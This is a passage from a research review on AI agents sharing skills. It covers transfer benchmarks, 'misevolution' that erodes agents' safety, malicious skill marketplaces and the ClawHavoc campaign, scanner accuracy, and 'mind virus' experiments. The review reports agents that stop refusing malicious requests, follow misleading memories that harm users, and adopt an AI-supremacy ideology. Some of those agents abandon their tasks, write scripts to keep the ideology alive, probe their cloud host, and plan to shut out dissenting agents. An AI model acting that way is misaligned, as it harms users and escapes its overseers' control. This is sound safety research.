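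The adapted skills also helped with agents and tasks they were not made for. The strong agent's pass rate on spreadsheets rose from 67.5 per cent to between 76.5 and 81.3 per cent, presumably because it had sometimes skipped the same checks. The spreadsheet skill adapted for GPT-4.1 mini raised that model's accuracy on a different set of questions about tables from 44.4 to 69.2 per cent.

### Robot skills passed between models

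The clearest gains from passing a strategy to a different model come from robotics. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose models controlled robot arms by writing code. After completing a task, the agent reviewed its records and wrote a skill containing advice, reusable code and notes on failed attempts.

The researchers then gave these skills to Kimi K3, a model that had not helped to write them. It attempted ten simulated household tasks, such as putting two cans in a basket, from five starting arrangements each. It could reset the scene and try again, so the researchers counted successes in the first episode, before any reset, separately from eventual successes:

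| Source of the skill | First-episode success | Eventual success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 12.0% | 48.0% | 180.8 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0% | 84.0% | 86.5 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.0% | 80.0% | 101.2 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.0% | 94.0% | 52.4 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66.0% | 92.0% | 54.9 min |

Kimi always received a skill for the same task, and one of the task's five arrangements was the one on which the source agent had built the skill. Copying a solution to that arrangement could therefore explain some of Kimi's successes, but not all. With Sol's skills, which were the least effective, Kimi succeeded in 21 of 50 first episodes. Even if those successes included all ten episodes with the familiar arrangement, Kimi succeeded in 11 of the other 40 (27.5 per cent), compared with six of 50 (12 per cent) without skills.

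A test on real robots had a similar result. Sol attempted six easy tasks five times each, and its success rate rose from 13.3 per cent (4 of 30 attempts) to 70.0 per cent (21 of 30) when it received Astra's skills. It went from never managing to press a button to doing so every time. Even with the skills, Sol sorted socks correctly in only two of five attempts, and its overall success rate stayed below the 91.7 per cent that Astra achieved on these tasks without any saved skill.

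Sol seems to have depended heavily on the code in its skills. In the simulator, removing the code from Sol's own skills and keeping the written advice reduced its first-episode success from 67.5 to 15.0 per cent, below the 27.5 per cent it achieved with no skill. Removing the code made little difference to first-episode success for the other three models, although all of them took longer. A model that struggles to turn advice into working code may need the code as well.

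Skills for a different task were less reliable. With one of these, Sol's first-episode success rose from 30 to 44 per cent, while Opus's fell from 60 to 56. Both agents finished sooner on average, but the average includes failed attempts, which can be short because the agent gave up.

### Learning from several agents

Belikova and colleagues also tested whether skills work better when they draw on several models' experience instead of one. They revised skills using records from either a single model or a mixture of models, then tested the skills across models. Skills from the mixture reached 73.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 36.0 to 59.4 per cent for those from a single model.

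A mixture of models may work better because it makes one model's peculiarities easier to separate from what the task requires. A check is probably worth including if five models all fail when they skip it, while a particular file name that only one of them needs probably isn't.

Belikova and colleagues were surprised to find that weaker source models produced more transferable skills than stronger ones, and suggest that imperfect attempts are more informative. In the robot study, by contrast, Fable had the highest first-episode success without skills and its skills helped Kimi most on that measure, while Sol had the lowest and its skills helped Kimi least. Given these conflicting results, we can't infer much about how useful skills will be to another agent from the strength of the model that wrote them.

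Experience from more tasks didn't help every method of revising skills. Belikova's team gave five systems records from either one task or five, then tested the revised skills on new tasks. With five tasks, the best system gained 18.0 points over the original skill, but another gained nothing and a third lost 3.9. The comparison changed both the amount and the variety of experience, so it can't separate their effects.

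Skills can also become too closely fitted to one kind of work. When the researchers revised a skill for handling PDFs using project managers' tasks, performance on those tasks rose by 11.7 points. When they revised it using data scientists' tasks, performance on those rose by 6.2 points. Using each revised skill on the other profession's tasks lowered performance by 4.8 to 7.5 points. A project manager may want a summary of a document, while a data scientist wants its tables in a form a program can read.

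*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) directly compares agents that pool their experience with agents that learn alone, which the SkillClaw study did not do. The agents improve by editing their own software, including their tools and working procedures, while the underlying model stays fixed during each stage. In the isolated version, each agent produces one offspring and learns only from its own history. In the pooled version, two parents share their code changes, the records of a failed task and the results, and each produces an offspring using the experience of both.

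The pooled version chooses parents by

score = performance × √novelty

Novelty measures how much the tasks an agent can solve differ from those the four most similar agents can solve. An agent with a performance of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.36 scores 0.30, while one with a performance of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.16 scores only 0.24. The rule keeps some unusual agents under consideration even if they aren't yet the best.

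Both versions produced the same number of agents and used the same models at corresponding stages. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best pooled agent solved 71.0 per cent and the best isolated agent solved 56.7 per cent. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, they solved 88.3 and 68.3 per cent.

The agents' histories suggest that pooling helped by combining improvements from separate lineages. Weng and colleagues identified nine important tool improvements. The best pooled agent had eight of them, five of which came from different parents, while the best isolated agent had five. The isolated population had also discovered the other four, but in lineages that couldn't pass them to its best agent. Pooling also helped agents recover from faults. When the researchers deliberately broke an agent's software, repairs took an average of 1.4 rounds with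 a healthy partner's experience and 5 rounds without it.

The fifth-best pooled agent solved 58.3 per cent of the SWE-bench problems, more than the best isolated agent, so the benefit wasn't limited to one exceptional agent. The pooled agents changed and tested what they received, unlike Rogers's copiers, which gained nothing as a population because they only copied.

The experiment is still a small basis for a general claim. The groups contained only two agents, and repeats are expensive because a full run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000 per method. The rule for choosing parents may also have contributed to the gain. However, the improvements carried over to other models. The best pooled agent beat the original agent software every time the researchers replaced its model with a different GPT or Claude model.

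### When inheritance helped

Inherited strategies helped most when the receiving agent lacked specific know-how. In SkillsBench, skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute this to training, which covers programming much better than specialist laboratory procedures. EvoMap's stronger model may have gained nothing from Genes because they contained little that was new to it.

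The strategy also had to fit the task, and in most of these experiments the researchers had made sure it did. Dong and colleagues describe the benefit from a hand-picked skill as an upper bound, because a working agent has to find the right skill among many that look relevant. They have designed a benchmark to measure how much having to search reduces the benefit, but haven't yet published results. According to Belikova and colleagues, earlier work found that much of the benefit disappears when agents search large, untidy collections.

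Agents can recover some of that loss by rewriting the skills they find. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* reports that adapting a skill to the particular request works well if the skill is already reasonably relevant and well made. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, searching for skills and refining them raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate from 57.7 to 65.5 per cent.

A model's strength doesn't predict whether it will benefit from an inherited strategy. Genes helped the weaker of EvoMap's two models, but ordinary skills harmed most of Lan's weak agents, and the weakest combination in SkillsBench gained the least. A strategy therefore needs to be tested on each new model that receives it, preferably against no strategy. The smallest Qwen model scored 14.7 points higher with Lan's adapted skills than with the originals, but only 2.7 points higher than with no skill,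 so a comparison with the originals alone would have made the adapted skills look much more useful than they were.

Most of these tests followed a strategy through only one handover. On EvoMap, an agent may fetch a strategy that several others have altered, and repeated rewriting can make a strategy worse. Nobody has taken a random sample of the Hub's Capsules, given them to agents with matching problems and measured how many more of those problems the agents solved with the Capsules than without.

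## Flaws passed on without an attacker, 2025 to 2026

Testing an agent on its task will often reveal a strategy that makes it worse at that task. A strategy that makes the agent less safe is harder to notice when the agent works as well as before, or better. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call such changes *misevolution*, meaning harmful change that arises from an agent's own learning, without an attacker.

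An agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it calls models and combines their answers) can all change as it learns. Designers usually reward a learning agent for completing tasks. If they reward nothing else, an update can weaken the agent's caution as a side effect.

### Four routes to harm

A model can become less safe by training itself. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding puzzles, tries to solve them and trains on the results. One small coding model refused 31.3 per cent of requests to write malicious software before this training and 0.6 per cent afterwards. Shao and colleagues note that safety declined even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Another agent learned to use a computer by practising on its own failures. It avoided phishing websites before the training but clicked on them afterwards.

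Memory can do similar damage without retraining. The researchers had a coding agent work on 50 ordinary software problems and write down strategies. Its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, refused 99.4 per cent of malicious requests without these strategies but only 54.4 per cent with them in its context. The share of malicious requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of putting a lot of coding advice before a request.

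In a second memory test, the researchers wrote 40 misleading histories, such as one in which customers gave high ratings whenever an agent granted a refund. Models took actions that harmed the user or the business in 71.8 per cent of cases on average with these histories in memory, and in none without them. In one case, a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. The test did not measure how often models learn such lessons themselves. In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, an agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it, after which its safety fell sharply.

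To test tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and invited the agent to make a tool, for example to unpack an archive. The second called for the same tool where safety mattered, for example on an archive that might write files outside the intended folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time. The tool was flawed in about half of these cases, while in the rest it was sound but the agent left out a necessary check.

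The workflow test used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows. The search started with one model giving one answer, and after 20 rounds on programming problems, the best workflow asked for three answers and picked one. The share of malicious requests refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, partly because the picking step favoured detailed answers and so chose working malicious code over a harmless simulation. A rough calculation shows the risk of picking from several answers. If each answer had an independent 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, and the workflow refused only when all three answers were refusals, it would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, of requests. Three answers from one model aren't independent, so the close match with the measured 5.6 per cent may be partly luck.

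Shao's team then tried simple remedies. They gave the model extra safety training, instructed agents with memories to treat those memories as references and decide for themselves, and added an instruction to the workflow's picking step to consider safety.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
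| Memory (coding strategies) | Refusals of malicious requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (misleading histories) | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals of malicious requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The safety training reversed most of a small loss, but the instructions restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. For tools that agents make themselves, the researchers propose scanning each new tool for weaknesses and having a model check it again before each reuse, but they didn't test this.

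### What another agent could inherit

Three of these four kinds of harm could pass to another agent as shared text. Strategies in memory are already text, and an agent can publish a tool as a skill with a script, or a workflow as code. An agent that receives a badly written tool would inherit its flaw, but whether it uses a sound tool carelessly depends on its own model. The damage from self-training is in the model's parameters, so another agent could inherit it only through open weights or distillation.

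This is an inference from the results of Shao and colleagues, who didn't pass flaws between agents. The handwritten histories come closest to a direct test, because the models followed records of experience they hadn't had.

Reading the inherited text might not reveal the problem. The agents in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) stored experience only from harmless tasks, so someone checking the store for harmful entries would find none. Yet in a simulated household, harmful requests soon succeeded much more often, and no model recovered its initial level of safety. Safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps. Deleting the store should help, because the model hasn't changed. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that unsafe responses dropped substantially when the researchers removed the memory.

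### Thirty rounds of rewriting

A strategy can also lose its value as agents rewrite it. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find problems in the expert-written skills from SkillsBench and improve the skills. Each model kept rewriting its own version for thirty rounds, without trying any task or learning whether the changes helped. Agents built on the same models then used the rewritten skills.

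With the original skills, the agents passed 40.2 per cent of the 87 tasks on average. The average was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 lower after five and 14.6 lower after thirty. By then every model had lost at least 10 points, and one had lost 23. Most of these figures come from a single attempt at each task, but GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the whole benchmark 16 times and scored lower with the rewritten skills every time.

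The researchers also tested the models on logic questions and medical calculations, both with and without skills. After thirty rewrites, the logic skills did not improve scores on average. Scores on the medical questions fell from 89.7 to 78.7 per cent, slightly below the 81.1 per cent achieved without a skill.

The cause seems to be that models drift towards what they would have written anyway. To find out what they would have written, Guo's team had each model write ten skills from a one-sentence topic, without seeing the expert's version. They split the expert's skill into items, such as list entries and blocks of code, and used a model to check which items appeared in each of the ten drafts. After thirty rounds, models had kept 84.2 per cent of the items that appeared in all ten drafts, but only 23.1 per cent of those that appeared in none.

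An expert's skill for retrying requests might warn that one supplier locks an account after four attempts. A model that had never seen the warning would be unlikely to write it, so a model rewriting the skill would tend to drop it and keep the general advice about pausing between attempts. Of such items that models dropped in the first rewrite, only 6 per cent were back in the skill after thirty rounds.

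Passing the skill to a different model wouldn't help much, because models tend to leave out the same things. On average, 82 per cent of the items missing from all of one model's drafts were also missing from another's. When GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol used each other's rewritten skills, both did worse than they did with the original skills.

To test the explanation, the researchers put lost items back into the rewritten skills. Restoring the items that no draft contained raised the average pass rate by 8.8 points, and restoring the other lost items raised it by 4.4. But the first group was about 1.8 times as large, so this comparison alone doesn't show that each of its items matters more. For a fairer comparison, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with two models, deleting equal amounts of text from the original skills. Deleting items that no draft contained lowered the pass rate by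 4.6 points on average, while deleting other items changed it by only 0.6.

Guo and colleagues used this finding to design SkillDiff, which makes agents pay more attention to the items that models wouldn't write themselves. It tags each of these items in the original skill and adds a note asking the agent to follow them as written. The pass rate averaged 4.8 points higher than with the untagged skill. All six models improved, but one gained 12.6 points and the other five averaged about 3. Guo and colleagues didn't test tags on randomly chosen items, so some of the gain could come from the tags and the note alone.

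SkillDiff can't restore what a rewrite has already removed. SkillDiff and the restoration method both need the expert's original, which an agent may not have if it fetches a much-altered copy.

Outside feedback makes rewriting much less harmful. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), a model that revised skills using only its own judgement improved briefly and then got much worse, while one that received outside feedback kept improving through four rounds. An agent gets such feedback if it runs a real test after adapting a stranger's strategy, but most Genes on EvoMap have no test or an empty one. Without a real test, repeated adaptation is likely to make the transmission term in the Price equation negative.

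### Credit among several skills

Even with feedback, it can be hard to tell which skill helped, because agents often load several at once. A common rule accepts a new skill if the agent's overall score rises. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* that this rule can't reveal whether the resulting set of skills contains a harmful one.

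Suppose an agent scores 50 per cent with skill A, and 60 per cent after adding skill B. With B alone it might score 70 per cent, which would mean A now lowers its score by 10 points, or 50 per cent, which would mean A raises it by 10. The rule doesn't include a test of B alone, so repeating its two tests can't distinguish these cases.

Removing each skill in turn would settle this example. If V(K) is the score with a set of skills K, the contribution of skill s is

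Δ_s = V(K) − V(K without s)

But this measure fails when skills overlap. Suppose two skills both explain how to retry a request, and the agent scores 50 per cent with neither and 60 per cent with either or both. Removing one changes nothing, so each looks useless, but removing both lowers the score by 10 points. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what a skill adds over every possible order of adding the skills. Here each skill adds 10 points if it comes first and nothing if second, so each gets credit for 5. The exact calculation soon takes a lot of computation, because ten skills can form 1,024 sets.

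Zhao and colleagues examined an agent that uses skills to decide what to remember from long conversations. It had accepted a skill for recording people's favourite activities after the agent's score rose by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing that skill made almost no difference. A basic skill for storing new facts contributed 0.084, but only 0.018 after the researchers removed one of the skills that worked with it. The results show that the agent had very little reason to accept the favourite-activities skill, but not that the skill was harmful, because the test could measure a single skill's contribution only to within about 0.04.

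The researchers' alternative also removes random groups of skills and considers the average loss. It accepted one of 12 proposed skills, compared with six under the ordinary rule, and raised success on simulated household tasks from 77.1 to 79.7 per cent.

A skill's contribution may also change with the kind of task. On a different set of questions, the skill for storing facts appeared to lower the score by 0.035, although this could be chance. An agent that adopts a stranger's strategy combines it with different skills and uses it on different tasks, so a long record of success with the publisher's agent is only weak evidence that the strategy will help the new agent.

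### Selection for traits that spread

Selection can do harm even if agents copy strategies perfectly, because the strategies that spread best may not be the ones that serve people best. Dan Hendrycks made a general version of this argument about AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

The argument starts from the claim that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, so traits that help a system spread will become more common. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, selection often favours "selfish" traits, which expand AIs' influence at people's expense. A system can have such a trait without intending any harm. For example, an AI may help people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to understand. People may adopt those systems because they work well, and so lose some control.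 If this continues, AIs could become so embedded in society that people can't reverse their influence.

The refund agent shows how the same thing could happen to a strategy. If customer service agents copied whichever strategies got the best ratings, granting every refund would spread, although it costs the shops money.

People can make useful strategies spread by setting the criteria for which ones get copied, as a breeder does, but only if those criteria cover everything they care about. In the AFlow experiment, people selected for success on programming problems and got a workflow that refused far fewer malicious requests. The criteria also need measurements that a publisher can't make up, unlike most of the inputs to EvoMap's ranking. And they have to apply wherever agents pick up strategies, since reviewing published skills does little if agents also exchange advice in direct messages.

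Competition makes this harder because a firm that skips a slow safety test can adopt new strategies sooner than one that runs it. Hendrycks's argument is therefore most convincing for open networks, where many independent owners decide what to copy, and least convincing for a firm that approves every skill its agents use.

### Validation and rollback

The main practical remedy for inherited flaws is to test each change before adopting it and restore the previous version if the change fails the test. However, Guo and colleagues report that Hermes Agent, an agent program from Nous Research, by default edits its skills without testing the changes.

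Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, describe a system that does test them:

1. An agent attempts a set of training tasks with its current skills.
2. A model reads up to five failed attempts and three successful ones, and updates a set of notes on what goes wrong and what works.
3. A model consults these notes and proposes one change, either a new skill or an edit to an existing one.
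4. The agent attempts separate validation tasks with the change in place. If it beats the best score so far, the change stays. Otherwise the system restores the previous skills.
5. In both cases, the notes record the change and its score, so that later proposals can avoid the same mistake.

For household tasks, one model first proposed a general skill for goal-directed action, which failed validation. Its next proposal, a rule never to return an item to the place it came from, passed. Across the experiments, five or six of every eight proposals failed validation.

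Tang's team then tested the final skills on new tasks from five benchmarks. Average accuracy was 12.3 to 23.9 points higher than without skills, depending on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 49.5 to 68.1 per cent. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from rollback, because the team didn't test a version without validation. The three rival methods also validate their changes but gained less, and removing the notes lowered Gemini's average on four benchmarks from 63.7 to 48.7 per cent.

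The validation sets were also small, with 10 to 40 tasks. Suppose an agent solves 30 per cent of such tasks, and its best score so far is 3 out of 10. After a change that has no effect, the agent still has a 35 per cent chance of scoring 4 or more, so that the change passes. A change that raises the agent's true success rate to 40 per cent has a 38 per cent chance of failing. More tasks would reduce both errors, but even a test with 40 tasks has a 67 per cent chance of missing a serious failure that a skill causes in one task out of a hundred.

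Validation with one model also doesn't guarantee that a skill will help another. Spreadsheet skills validated with a small Qwen model cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy from 50.5 to 18.1 per cent. The skills contained workarounds, such as writing Python commands on a single line, that helped the small model avoid errors but stopped Gemini from writing complete scripts.

The most serious gap is that a performance test can't detect harm it doesn't measure. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) states the general rule that evidence of capability is not evidence of safety. Shao's refund agent would pass any test based on customer ratings. Some flaws also appear only on later tasks. The flaw in the archive-unpacking tool, for example, did no harm until an archive contained a dangerous path. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) notes that existing safety evaluations score a skill file as supplied,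 and instead examines whether a saved skill is unsafe on a later task.

Shao and colleagues therefore recommend running a separate set of safety tests before every update and keeping a permanent log of changes and saved versions known to be safe. The tests would have caught the fall in refusals after AFlow's search, because the researchers found it with such a test. They wouldn't catch a harm that nobody had thought to test for, so the ability to roll back later also matters.

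To roll back a flaw discovered later, people need to know which skill caused it and which agents used that skill. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agent Skills*, also point out that a lasting change to a skill can reach other users, so a reviewer has to consider more than the task that prompted it. They compared eight agent systems with a list of the functions needed to manage skills safely. They found 15 functions that a system performed only partly or could not be shown to perform, and 14 of these involved recording what skills did and using those records to correct the skills.

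## Malicious skills and ideas that spread themselves, 2026

Misevolution can make a strategy harmful without anyone intending it, but an attacker can also write a harmful strategy and publish it. Software has long had this problem. Most programs include components that strangers wrote, which make up the program's supply chain. An attacker who tampers with one popular component can reach everyone who uses it.

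*ClawHub Security Signals (2026)*, a study of the public marketplace for OpenClaw agents, describes an installed skill as part of the agent's effective program. A skill's scripts can do whatever ordinary code can do, and its written instructions can lead the agent to do harm with tools it already has. Either way, the agent normally acts with its user's permissions, so if the user can open the company's contracts and send email, a malicious skill may be able to do both.

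*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users approve and what a skill does. Users tend to approve a whole skill without checking its contents, and it can then read files, download code and contact other computers without asking again. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL showed that a skill advertised as an image converter could install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

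### How many public skills are malicious

Estimates of the share of dangerous skills range from 0.16 per cent to more than 30 per cent, mostly because researchers count different things. Liu, Wang and colleagues searched two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, for 14 kinds of weakness. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, searched the same marketplaces a month later, but only for deliberate attacks. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) counted the warnings that ClawHub itself attached to skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined a later copy of ClawHub and included a manual review of the suspicious skills.

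| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132, December 2025 | At least one weakness, deliberate or not | 26.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | 26,502 on ClawHub, to March 2026 | Labelled suspicious or malicious | Over 30% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380, January 2026 | Confirmed malicious | 0.16% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 on ClawHub, April 2026 | Confirmed malicious | 0.95% |

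The 26.1 per cent includes careless mistakes as well as attacks. Liu, Wang and colleagues found the most severe patterns in 5.2 per cent of skills and thought these strongly suggested malicious intent. The second study confirmed only a small share of suspicious skills as malicious. A pattern search flagged 4,287 of the 98,380 skills. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and recorded what it did. Two reviewers confirmed 157 of the 762 that behaved suspiciously as malicious.

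That figure is a minimum, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9 per cent were attacks the test had missed. At that rate, there would be about 78 more among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2 per cent of the sample contained triggers that the test never set off. The researchers don't say how many of those would have done harm, so the true total could be much higher.

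Some of the 157 skills may also be harmless. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) rechecked them by hand in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and agreed that 95 were malicious. They judged 34 harmless and the other 28 either risky without ill intent or impossible to classify. The marketplaces had removed all 157 after Liu and Chen's team reported them, and the team treated the removals as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious. The recheck suggests that the marketplaces may have relied heavily on the team's report.

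A few publishers account for much of the problem, and one was behind 54.1 per cent of the 157 skills. *MalSkillBench (2026)* collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Most used the same form of deception, and only 193 remained after Yang and colleagues removed duplicates. Hu and colleagues found that many of the publishers with the most risky skills were companies that meant no harm. These companies' skills ran code or contacted outside services because the job required it.

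### ClawHavoc and the marketplace's response

The main marketplace incident of early 2026 was a campaign called ClawHavoc. Yang and colleagues date its discovery to February, by which time attackers had put hundreds of malicious skills, disguised as useful tools, on ClawHub. Hu and colleagues cite articles in The Verge and Tom's Hardware about malicious submissions to ClawHub. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that malicious skills of this period tried to steal private information from Macs and redirect cryptocurrency.

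Counts of the campaign's malicious skills vary. *ClawHub Security Signals* reports that an early audit by the security firm Koi found 341 among 2,857 skills, and later 824. Jiang and colleagues give 1,184. *SKILLLITE (2026)* cites a March statement by Cisco that the campaign had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20 per cent of the marketplace. ClawHub listed 18,412 skills on 9 March, and 800 would be about 4 per cent of those, so the 20 per cent presumably refers to an earlier, smaller ClawHub.

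Marketplaces responded by scanning skills automatically and showing users the results. ClawHub combined VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many antivirus programs, with its own language model, and has since added scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent. It also removed many skills. Of the 627 malicious skills in the April copy, only 23 were still identifiable on 15 July, all labeled malicious or suspicious. But removing a listing leaves installed copies in place, as revocation does on EvoMap.

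*MalSkills (2026)* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills that had got past the security checks on three marketplaces. Two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, run no scanner, according to Yang and colleagues, although skillsmp.com lists over four million skill files.

### What the scanners miss

Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners, including one they built themselves, on 27,111 skills from the marketplace skills.sh. All five flagged only 33 of the skills, or 0.12 per cent. That figure overstates the disagreement, because the scanners also agreed on 18,709 skills, or 69 per cent, which none of them flagged. At least one scanner flagged each of the other 8,402, and 72 per cent of those were flagged by only one.

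Scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, most skills with a malicious verdict had signs of malware in their code, which NVIDIA's scanner mostly doesn't look for. A majority vote would therefore discard many warnings that only one scanner can give. But many lone warnings are false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that scanners often flag a sensitive action, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill needs that action to work.

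To see how much context helps, Holzbauer's team had a language model compare the skill in each of 2,887 flagged cases with the software project it came from. Only 15, or 0.52 per cent, still looked suspicious. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. They also had to leave out ClawHub, the marketplace that ClawHavoc hit, because its skills don't come with a project to compare.

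Even a fairly accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. The best detector in Yang and colleagues' tests missed 7.0 per cent of malicious skills and flagged 6.3 per cent of harmless ones. At those error rates, it would catch 583 of the 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 ClawHub skills from April, but it would also flag about 4,130 harmless ones, so roughly one warning in eight would be right. The best detector that a marketplace uses missed fewer malicious skills (4.9 per cent) but flagged 17.8 per cent of harmless ones, so only about one in twenty of its warnings would be right.

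Performance in the field may be worse. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two security experts judge 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. ClawHub's three scanners caught between 21.67 and 61.06 per cent of the skills that the experts thought needed human review. The experts were looking for any definite concern, not just malice, so a malware scanner would miss some of these.

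### Signing, provenance, permissions and review

A publisher *signs* a skill by using a secret key to compute a code from the skill's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. The content-based identifiers in GEP show that a record hasn't changed, but a signature also ties it to a publisher.

Holzbauer and colleagues found that two marketplaces pointed to 121 skills in abandoned projects that a stranger could have taken over, replacing the skills. Users had downloaded one of these skills 2,032 times. The researchers reserved the account names to protect them. An agent that required the original publisher's signature would have rejected a replacement. But a signature doesn't stop a malicious publisher from signing malware, or a thief from using a stolen key.

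A *provenance record* states who wrote a skill, which version it is and which earlier skill it builds on. A marketplace that finds a bad skill can use these records to look for skills derived from it. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend better provenance data and unchanging copies of each skill, so that users receive the version that a reviewer saw. But the Agent Skills format doesn't require provenance data, and agents on EvoMap rarely publish it. An agent that rewrites a skill can also leave out its source. Agents can also turn poisoned experience into skills of their own, and an accurate record would then name a trusted agent as the author. Xiong and Zhang make the general point that signed provenance certifies only something narrow, which doesn't include safety.

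*Limited permissions* reduce the damage when a bad skill gets through. Hu and colleagues recommend giving each skill only the access it needs, for example by running it in a sandbox and letting it contact only approved addresses. A skill that sorts invoices could then read only one folder. But if it also has to email the invoices to an accountant, it needs permission to send email, which it could misuse unless it can send only to the accountant's address.

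Marketplaces would have almost no declared permissions to build on. Xiong and Zhang found signs of privileged access, such as running commands or using the network, in 85.06 per cent of the ClawHub skills they could read. Their program found 153,986 such signs, of which only 450 came from permissions the skills had formally declared. The rest came from patterns in the text, such as web addresses, which are a rough guide to what a skill does. Without declarations, the agent's software has to infer what access a skill should get.

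*Review* by people can take a skill's purpose into account, but marketplaces grow faster than reviewers can read. ClawHub nearly doubled in 91 days, to 65,175 listings in June, and 77.86 per cent of them had no stars and no comments. A reviewer also approves only one version of a skill, and an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can change the next. A review that checks only for malice can miss honest skills that are dangerous because they give the agent too much authority, a gap that *Beyond Maliciousness (2026)* sets out to measure. An attacker who later tricks the agent can use whatever access the skill gave it.

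### Mind viruses in a team of six

A *mind virus* is an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on to other agents, so it can spread without the marketplace that a malicious skill usually needs. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether such ideas can spread through ordinary messages. It used an evolutionary search, in which a language model produced the variations, to find messages that spread well.

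In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. They took tasks from a common queue, edited the same files and could message one another. One agent started with instructions to promote an ideology and could only send messages. It could reach all the others in one network, while in another it could reach only one agent, which could then reach the rest.

The researchers tried two mostly benign ideologies (concern for whales and for AI welfare) and two harmful ones (the dominance of one country over others and of AI over people).

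The researchers measured adoption from each agent's private memory file because judging it from conversations gave noisy results. At the end of a run, an agent learned that its context was about to disappear and had one last turn to save what mattered to it. A language model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clearly advocating the ideology, counted as adoption. An agent that had merely noted a colleague's strange messages about whales wouldn't count. The measure depends on agents using the file. DeepSeek V3.2 didn't write about AI welfare in its memory, which the researchers attribute mainly to limited ability.

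The harmful ideologies spread less well than the benign ones, and the results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were immune to the AI supremacy ideology, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B were susceptible. Benign ideologies spread in both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, the two models the researchers studied most. Adoption was low in the network where the first agent could reach only one other agent, because the idea had to be passed on twice and the second handover usually failed.

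Adopting an ideology changed what the agents did. A team of Haiku agents started designing software to translate whale calls. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy abandoned their coding tasks, and some wrote files and scripts meant to keep the ideology alive. In one of 20 trials, an agent probed the cloud system it was running on. Agents also discussed how to convert or shut out agents that hadn't joined, including in conversations the original agent took no part in. None of this did real damage, and the more harmful actions were rare.

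### A chain of brief encounters

Six agents in constant contact can keep reminding one another of an idea. To find out whether an idea could travel through a large, loose network, the researchers had agents meet in pairs:

1. An agent that carries the idea meets an agent that has never seen it. Each has ten turns and its own separate computer.
2. A language model checks whether the new agent has saved the idea, together with enough instructions to make it likely to pass the idea on.
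3. The system erases the conversation. The new agent keeps only its files.
4. Agents that adopted the idea go on to meet new agents, and the researchers record the share of meetings that succeed at each step.

Like OpenClaw agents, the agents in this experiment could edit a file of standing instructions that loads each time they start. For the ideologies, the researchers also asked the agents questions that would reveal their views, such as how to shut down a group of outdated AI agents.

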